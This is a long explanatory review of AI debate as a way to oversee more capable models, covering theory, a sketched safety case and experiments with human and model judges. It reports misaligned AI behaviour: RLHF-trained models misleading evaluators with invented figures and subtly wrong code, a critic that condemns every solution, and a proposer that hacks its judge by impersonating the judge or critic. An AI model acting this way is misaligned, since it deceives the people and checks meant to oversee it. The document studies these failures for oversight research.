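6. At the last level the judge rules on a claim simple enough to check, and the proposer gains or loses by the gap between the ruling and the estimator's probability.

The estimator receives the opposite of whatever the proposer gets. In the example with ten ranges, suppose for simplicity that the judge could check a whole range directly. The estimator knows that exactly one range contains a factor but not which one, so it gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and the main claim a probability of 0. These estimates are consistent. The lying proposer picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low. It gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the judge finds no factor and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. It cannot do better without knowing where the factor is.

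If the number is prime and the proposer knows it, the proposer gets 0.1 every time under the same estimates. Honesty is now rewarded more than obfuscation, even though nobody has located an error.

The proof guarantees that honesty wins only under two conditions. The proposer must be able to answer every subclaim that its argument uses, and the argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. The argument about ranges has ρ = 10, because lowering ten probabilities from 1 to 0.9 lowered the conclusion's probability from 1 to 0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more stable example, in which two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

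Under these conditions, an honest proposer can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average in a debate of *d* rounds, whatever the estimator does. A suitable estimator can also limit any proposer's earnings to that amount multiplied by its rate of correct answers, plus a small margin. A proposer that answers correctly 70 per cent of the time therefore earns at most about 70 per cent of what honesty would earn. This limit does not require stability. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, so its failure is to leave some true answers unrewarded, not to reward false ones. Long mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one bad step ruins them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those by computer.

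Stability also affects how long training takes. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, a critic that guesses where the error is needs on the order of 100,000 debates to catch it once. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful training signal, or about 1,000 when ρ is 4.

However, a suitable estimator may require a lot of computation. The bound on its computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem also shows only that such an estimator exists. The proof constructs it using the true answers, which the protocol is supposed to find. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator another way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always faces a strong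 reply.

The original preprint contained an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who joined as co-authors corrected it by changing the definition of stability, and the revised proof appeared in July 2026.

Chen and colleagues use a related condition to remove the need for a second player. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers it relies on are wrong. A proposer would then have to falsify many answers to change the result, which makes spot checks effective. If a false result requires errors in at least 5 per cent of the answers, 60 random checks will find one about 95 per cent of the time. The proposer must also prove that it combined the answers correctly, which it can do with established methods for verifying computations. Chen and colleagues' proofs cover only robust computations and a class of mathematically simple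 information sources. Earlier work had already shown that no efficient single-player proof exists for arbitrary computations that depend on human answers.

### An attempt to train the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate and presented the results at an AAAI Summer Symposium. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The proposer and estimator both started as copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge and decided each final claim by majority vote.

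Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. The estimator learned at every iteration from the commercial models' rulings on its subclaims. Its penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so an estimator that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. Reinforcement learning updated the proposer every fifth iteration.

Neither player improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities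 stayed near 0.5.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural because an incentive that favours honesty at equilibrium does not give gradient-based training a usable path to that equilibrium. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but it can't show that the protocol is the cause. The smallest proposer learned only every fifth iteration, so it received at most 20 updates, and a model that cannot split a claim into related subclaims cannot yet play the game. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates as limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They also report only training measurements and do not compare final accuracy with other forms of debate. The experiment does show that stable arguments and sensible probabilities don't appear just because the rules reward them. The estimator failed even though it received more feedback than the protocol provides,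 since the judge in a real debate rules only on the last claim.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Their case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

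The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has brought the agent close to equilibrium, that near equilibrium the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, that continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment, and that the setting can tolerate that many errors. The last claim rests partly on the agent working in an isolated data centre that the company resets after each run.

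The sketch has gaps where the original argument has weak premises. Showing that training reaches equilibrium requires a guarantee against exploration hacking, which is still missing, and Guan and Hou's failed training runs do not help to show it. A low error rate requires a protocol that resists obfuscation, stable arguments, and human judges without large systematic errors. Prover-estimator debate offers a proof for the first requirement. Buhl and colleagues leave a blank in their sketch for evidence of stability, and they expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

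Their sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so a research report could meet the definition while misleading readers through its choice of which true statements to include. They note that debates about whether a report contains untrue claims might miss this. They also warn that turning what a model knows from experience into explicit arguments might take very large trees of claims. Training could then fail to bring out that knowledge even if the game doesn't reward the model for hiding it.

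## Experiments with human judges

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch depends on human judges making no large systematic errors. Experiments can measure how often judges err after reading arguments written to convince them, and test whether they err less often when an opponent replies.

### Training one side to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens without an opponent in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. When a model argues for its own answer and nobody replies, RLHF is a form of consultancy in which the judge's verdict is the reward.

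The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. For reading, the researchers took questions from QuALITY and kept two options for each, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it. Evaluators could consult the passage, but they had only three minutes and passages average about 5,000 tokens. For programming, the model wrote solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark, which supplies an average of 34 tests per problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 university students who knew Python, paid them more for correct verdicts, and did not tell them whether an output came from before or after training.

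The rewards came from substitutes for these evaluators' verdicts. One reading model was rewarded using predicted verdicts, based on what other people had decided about similar arguments without a time limit. Another was rewarded using preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. No large collection of human verdicts on programs existed, so the researchers watched their evaluators work and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore gave a program full reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This measure agreed with the evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

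| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares evaluators' judgments on the same set of questions. On the reading task, guessing would be wrong half the time, and evaluators were wrong more often than that after the model was trained on predicted verdicts.

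Lack of effort does not explain the change. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of individual evaluators got worse, depending on the reward. Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that errors in the original rewards caused the problem.

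The untrained model had also invented evidence, but often badly. It might cite something irrelevant, or begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Training made the false arguments consistent. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented figures for the economic benefits, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The effect was similar in the programming task, which involved no rhetoric. The trained model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first. One of the trained model's programs passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators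 to rely more on tests.

The researchers tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. A similar detector had ranked bad outputs above good ones 99.3 per cent of the time on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF model, the new detector did little better than guessing, possibly because this model did not represent its wrong programs as wrong. A model can learn to produce whatever people approve of without representing any of it as misleading, and then a detector has no such representation to find.

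The models were small, with seven billion parameters, and the evaluators were rushed. Careful reviewers with more time would presumably do better. But the habits the models learned against a stand-in for human judgement also worked on people who had taken no part in the training, and that finding carries over to debate.

### Early debates between people

The first tests of two-sided argument on these reading questions used human debaters. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two results in 2022, one for debates with one turn per side and one for debates with two turns. Neither format helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

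Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later, in *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023), using a different design in which the debaters could read the whole story but the judge could not. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can bring that evidence up, so debate helped partly by exposing omissions as well as false statements. The researchers found no such benefit when they tried language models in place of the human debaters.

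### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) again hid the story from the judges but replaced the human debaters with copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The stories were science fiction with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Each debater defended an assigned answer over three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. A lone consultant got 300 words per turn so that both kinds of transcript had the same maximum length.

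Khan and colleagues did not train the debaters for the task. They used best-of-16 sampling, with another copy of GPT-4-Turbo picking the argument it rated most likely to persuade the judge. This copy could not see the story. Debaters and consultants could also quote from the story. Software labelled a quotation verified if it matched the text exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

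Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a trial period. They selected judges by how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions, to avoid using the answer key. The final test produced 953 judgements. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate. In earlier work, people who could read the text had scored 89 per cent on the same class of questions, and the researchers expected such readers to score at least that high on the questions selected for this study.

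Judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. After non-interactive debates, they were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and they were right on 94 per cent of those. A developer could use a confidence cut-off like this to decide which verdicts should affect training. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

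When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had made a weak case, often by picking poor quotations. In consultancy, it was usually because the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passages. A consultant can cause this second kind of error without saying anything false. The same failure had appeared with human consultants.

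### What hidden text and verified quotations contribute

An invented example shows how much the quotations can matter. The judge has to decide whether a captain turned her ship around because of a fuel leak or a passenger's threat, and without the story can only guess. One debater quotes the captain reading the fuel gauge, and the opponent cannot deny that the line is in the story. The opponent can quote the threat, which is also real, and leave out that it comes two chapters later. The honest debater then quotes the line that shows the order of events.

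The dishonest debater in this example can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, much like the interested parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Khan and colleagues wrote that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over guessing from the question alone, while a single advocate, who was wrong half the time, raised it by 18. Some of those 18 points must come from learning anything about the story, so the remaining 10 are the fairest rough measure of what the opponent added. Even this gain may depend on the quotation tool, which all the human protocols included, because an opponent who can produce a verified passage is more useful to the judge than one who can only assert that the passage exists.

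The judge's handicap is also unusually easy to remedy when it comes from hidden text, because the judges could understand the decisive sentence as soon as someone showed it to them. A person who oversees a system with better mathematical judgement than their own has a harder problem, because reading one more line may not be enough. Khan and colleagues listed this as a limitation and added that stronger models may know things from their training that no source states in quotable form. A judge who trusts only quotations would disregard such knowledge, and a debater rewarded for winning verdicts would have little reason to mention it.

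### Judges who already hold a view

People often have prior opinions about questions that matter to them, unlike questions about an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. The researchers screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, following prompts and citing reference sources that the researchers had supplied. Judges recorded an initial opinion, took part in three rounds in which they could ask questions, and gave a final verdict.

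Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 consultancies. The 15.2-point figure in the paper's abstract is the difference between mainstream judges' final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Compared with their own starting points, mainstream judges and sceptics gained almost the same amount from debate (6.9 and 7.0 points), but consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. A statistical test of whether prior belief changes the advantage of debate was inconclusive.

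In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3 per cent of these judges still had the right answer at the end. In another 83 sessions, the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and 74.7 per cent of these judges switched to the right answer. The truth was therefore easier to argue for, even without an opponent. Accuracy across these sessions still fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent, because more judges had started with the right answer than with the wrong one.

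A programmer who relies on a single code critic is in much the same position as these judges. McAleese and colleagues found that critics which catch more real bugs also report more bugs that don't exist, which is a greater concern when nobody argues against the critic.

Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who were initially right and at least 70 per cent confident, 13.1 per cent switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7 per cent after consultancy. Among those who were equally confident but wrong, only a third switched to the right answer after a debate. Slightly more did so after consultancy, though the difference could be due to chance. Among judges with little confidence in a wrong answer, 61.5 per cent corrected it after a debate. A model trained on verdicts like these would often go unrewarded for defending a truth that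 contradicts a judge's firm belief.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Judges who had heard one adviser would have done better to report 50 per cent confidence every time, which scores 0.25.

The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* extends the human study to climate change and reports a 4 to 10 per cent advantage for debate over consultancy across the two subjects.

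### Debate without a hidden document

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on a difference in ability between debaters and judges instead of a hidden source. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges were people with no expertise in the subject. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The debate then concerned a narrower claim, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

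Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. With consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance. The debate result is important because it shows that debaters helped people improve without access to a hidden document, but it is modest. Judges who chose at random between the two options after the debate would have averaged 50 per cent, so more than half of the rise could come from debates that made judges doubt their first answers without informing them. The consultancy group also started about ten points higher, which left it with fewer errors to correct.

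The researchers also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0, which provides no statistical support for that description. The researchers recorded 507 human decisions over five experiments, about 100 per experiment, which is too few to detect small effects.

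Weighted voting by several judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best human result in the study. Voting works when some judges are right for reasons that the others lack, and the researchers had made sure to include judges with each of the two general beliefs. Voting would help much less if every judge shared the same misconception.

### What these verdicts would reward

None of the two-sided studies used verdicts as a reward, but their results show what the reward would have been at the start of training. If judges are right with probability *a* after a debate, the debater with the right answer wins with probability *a* and the other wins with probability 1 − *a*. Being right is therefore worth an extra

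*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1.

The same formula works for consultancy when consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often. It gives the last two columns of the table.

| Experiment | How models produced arguments | Accuracy before or without arguments | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Extra reward for truth, consultancy | Extra reward for truth, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
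| Khan and colleagues | Best of 16 | 60% | 78% | 88% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | Prompts | 61–63% | 60% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Carro and colleagues | Prompts | 41–51% | 49% | 58% | About 0 | 0.15 |

Having an opponent makes truth more rewarding by a similar amount in all three experiments, but the overall advantage of arguing for the truth varies much more. With verified quotations from a hidden story, a debater would lose most of its reward by taking the wrong side. On Carro and colleagues' questions it would lose little, and a small advantage in rhetoric could offset that loss.

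These figures describe models that had not practised against the judge, and they may overstate the honest side's advantage. Khan and colleagues point out that their models had already been through RLHF, which tends to make them better at arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones. They did not know whether debate would work with deceptive models. Carro and colleagues had to instruct debaters to hold to an assigned line of reasoning, because models tuned for truthfulness might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words. Some of the honest side's advantage may therefore come from its opponent's lack of practice at lying, and training would provide that practice.

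Best-of-16 sampling applies a limited kind of pressure to persuade. It can only choose among arguments that the model would already have written fairly often, and in Khan and colleagues' study another model did the choosing, so debaters had little opportunity to discover mistakes that only people make. The researchers tested debaters of many different strengths only on model judges, so the results from human judges cannot show whether people become more or less accurate as debaters become more persuasive.

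All three experiments also assigned the answers, so no model chose what to defend. They therefore measure judge accuracy but not proposer accuracy. An extra reward of 0.40 for being right should encourage a proposer to choose right answers, but whether it does depends on what the players learn during training.

### Training debaters and then asking people

In experiments with human judges, one-sided training has had bad results, and two-sided argument without training has had fairly good ones. None of the experiments described here tested two-sided training with human judges. Kenton and colleagues trained both players but used a model as the judge, and they caution that their setup differs in important ways from people overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves.

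The expense of human verdicts makes them hard to use throughout training. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements in a little over a thousand hours of paid time, or at least nine minutes each. At that rate, a training run with 100,000 debates would need more than 15,000 hours. Developers would almost certainly train against a model of human judgement instead, as Wen and colleagues did, and would then face the same risk that arguments which exploit the model also work on people.

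Testing for that risk takes much less human labour. Researchers could repeat Wen and colleagues' reading experiment with a critic that trains alongside the proposer, and use human evaluators only before and after training. Wen and colleagues' human evaluations took 150 hours. In their experiment, which had no critic, training on predicted verdicts raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41 to 65 per cent. If debate training protects human judges, that share should rise much less, or fall, when the evaluators also read the critic's reply.

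## Experiments with model judges and trained debaters

Model judges are cheap enough to supply the reward throughout training, so researchers can see how arguments change when debaters train against the same judge for a long time. In an early attempt, which Anthropic described in autumn 2023, researchers trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for either of two answers to a QuALITY question before a judge that could not see the story. Each side wrote one argument without reading the other's. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. The accuracy of a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent. Training the judge probably produced most of the gain, since stronger debaters did not clearly improve its accuracy.

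In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers trained a small Llama model to debate the same kind of question before a fixed judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time, although they were right only half the time. The fine-tuned judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during debate training. Training a model as a lone consultant brought no comparable rise.

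Both experiments hid a text from the judge. A 2024 Google DeepMind paper, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested untrained debaters on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on those problems. The main 2026 experiments also let the judge read the whole problem, so the debaters' only advantage over the judge was greater ability. The proposer also chose its own answer, so its accuracy could be measured.

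### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate without any training. The tasks are 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. In each of five pairings, a stronger model plays both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judges. The proposer gives an answer and defends it. The critic decides whether it agrees and argues for that view, so it doesn't have to attack a right answer. Consultancy works the same way without the critic.

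The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for acceptances and one for rejections. The F1 score for acceptances combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and it is high only if both are high. Like the Matthews correlation coefficient, macro-F1 is low for a judge that accepts everything.

The last two columns of the table come from a review of transcripts. They give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer for itself.

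| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, consultancy to debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (within chance) | 82% | 31% |
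| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (within chance) | 67% | 53% |

The Qwen gain in the first row depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain falls to 7.3 points, which is still well beyond chance.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's speech as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate did not help, critic and judge were about equally good at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's speech instead of checking it. With only five pairings, each meeting both conditions or neither, the comparison cannot show how much each condition matters.

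To isolate the effect of the judge's ability, the researchers gave the Qwen transcripts from the first row to a stronger judge, the same 122B model that had played the debaters. Its macro-F1 after consultancy was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the original judge. After debate, both judges scored about 0.83 or 0.84. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge could already do most of what the critic did for the weaker one.

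In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than after consultancy, and they rejected right answers about as often. Debate therefore seems to have done more than make judges reject more answers, which alone could have raised macro-F1 because the score is low for a judge that accepts nearly everything.

In those three pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a rebuttal removed the incentive to bluff. The critics here were not rewarded for winning, so they had little reason to bluff and rebuttals had few bluffs to expose.

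The judges' scores after debate came within three points of the critics' own. A judge that relies this heavily on the critic gives a good reward as long as the critic argues for what it believes, but debate training rewards the critic for winning.

### Selecting the most successful arguments

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment applies that pressure without changing any weights. In the main version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the solutions and critiques, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B judges them. The judge answers with a single word, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes, this is correct". The 28 questions come from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them). Arcadia chose questions that Sonnet solved more than 5 and at most 60 per cent of the time, to leave room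 for improvement.

A hypothetical example shows why selecting critiques might help. A correct program scores 0.6 after each of three critiques. A wrong program scores 0.8 after two critiques and 0.2 after a third, which contains a working counterexample. Both programs average 0.6. If the critic always uses its most damaging critique, the wrong program's score falls to 0.2, and a proposer that selects the higher-scoring program picks the correct one. But selection uses only the scores, so it would favour the wrong program if the 0.2 had instead come from a bluff against the correct one.

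Without a critic, stronger selection made the proposer win more often on the programming problems but lowered its accuracy. On the grid puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic that was only prompted to attack raised accuracy on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no clear difference on any of the three tasks.

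To check whether the proposer had simply needed to think at greater length, the researchers gave it a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques helped on half of the ten programming questions, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to the critic's ability to find a numerical counterexample. In its main example, the program relies on a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The formula fits the sample case in the problem. In a weak critique, the critic tried a network with two arms of one step each, calculated an average of 6, and reported that the formula also gives 6. The judge put the program's chance of being correct at 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same network and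 reported a counterexample, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one arm, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other arm from there takes three more steps on average. The formula does fail on this network, so the judge was right to reject the program. But selection rewarded the winning critique even though it made a false claim about the true value, and the two critiques differed mainly in whether their mistake happened to agree with the formula.

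Several features of the experiment could hide a benefit from better critics. Stronger selection relies on fewer critiques from each pool, which makes the estimates noisier. The researchers also switched off Sonnet's reasoning to save money, so the critic often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before it found a real one. This made the judge less likely to accept the real one.

According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's score over many critiques of a solution helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The benefit of additional critiques may therefore come less from adversarial pressure than from averaging many scores from an unreliable judge.

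### A critic that learned to attack everything

Unlike best-of-N, training can build habits that were rare at the start. This happened in an experiment that ran at about the same time as Google DeepMind's and that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The main judge was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the short version of the debate, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the long version, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic had the last word.

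Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the correct answers. But in the long version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution it read, repeatedly and emphatically calling solutions incomplete or insufficient without showing an error. In the long version, it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. When Qwen itself was the judge, it also rejected a growing share of correct solutions, but the change was slower and smaller. Debate had no visible advantage with that judge, which could already tell almost all correct solutions from incorrect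 ones before training.

These results come from a single run of each version, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the single player. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen had nearly mastered the problems beforehand. They think this is why the researchers artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

### How accuracy can rise while critiques get worse

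The proposer can learn even from a judge that rejects most of its right answers, because training depends on how rewards compare. In the Qwen experiment, the model answered each question eight times, and training reinforced the answers whose rewards were above the average of the eight. If a critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, the same answers remain above average.

The invented figures below are for a question with eight answers, four of them right. Each answer's reward is the share of the judge's votes that accept it.

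| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Average reward | Right answers compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 40% | 70% | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Harsh | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Unbeatable | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The harsh critic makes the judge less accurate, but training still favours right answers, as in the earlier example of 100 problems. Here it favours them half as strongly as with the mild critic. This is plausible as long as the critic sometimes finds real errors, because bluffs can defeat any answer, and wrong answers can also lose to real objections.

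Once the critic wins every time, the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is right. In practice the proposer would still win a few votes, and training would reinforce whatever won them, such as a confident tone. Accuracy could then fall rather than stay flat. Proposer accuracy can therefore remain stable despite a good deal of judge hacking by the critic, then drop when the critic gets slightly better at it.

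### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and kept half for testing. Their Gemini proposer had more left to learn than Qwen. They compared debate with two kinds of training that have no critic. In one, the same judge votes after seeing only the solution. In the other, an answer key replaces the judge and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which shows roughly what the model could learn from an accurate reward.

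| Training | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The claim that debate recovers about 45 per cent of the gap comes from these peaks. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The percentage is debate's gain over the judge alone divided by the answer key's gain. Both gains are small, so the percentage is sensitive to small errors. If debate's true peak were 73.7 per cent, the lower end of its 95 per cent interval, the share recovered would be 23 per cent. If instead the answer key's true peak were 75.9 per cent, the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66 per cent. The researchers estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak of the two judged methods. They warn that this overstates the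 certainty, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

They consider what happens after accuracy peaks more important. When the judge worked alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and stayed there. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps its accuracy is more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

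When the judge worked alone, the proposer hacked it by inserting comments into its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent of the way. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Over training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic was included, the proposer did not develop the impersonation, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

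Two attempted remedies that did not use a critic made hacking worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge's preferences even faster. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions.

Hacking might have come later under debate simply because the proposer was changing more slowly. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The three runs with the judge alone differed only in their random seeds, so they don't rule out this explanation. However, slower learning would not obviously lead to a higher peak before the decline, and it would not explain why both players seemed to have finished learning well before the end of training.

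Irving and colleagues had feared that training would cycle between honesty and lying. The researchers tested for this by pitting players from one stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier or later stages, and saw no sign of it. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40 per cent. After that, neither gained consistently on the other.

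### Word limits and the last word

The critic settled on two kinds of attack. It pointed to steps the solution had skipped or left unjustified, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, which won some votes but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic frequently conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it almost never did.

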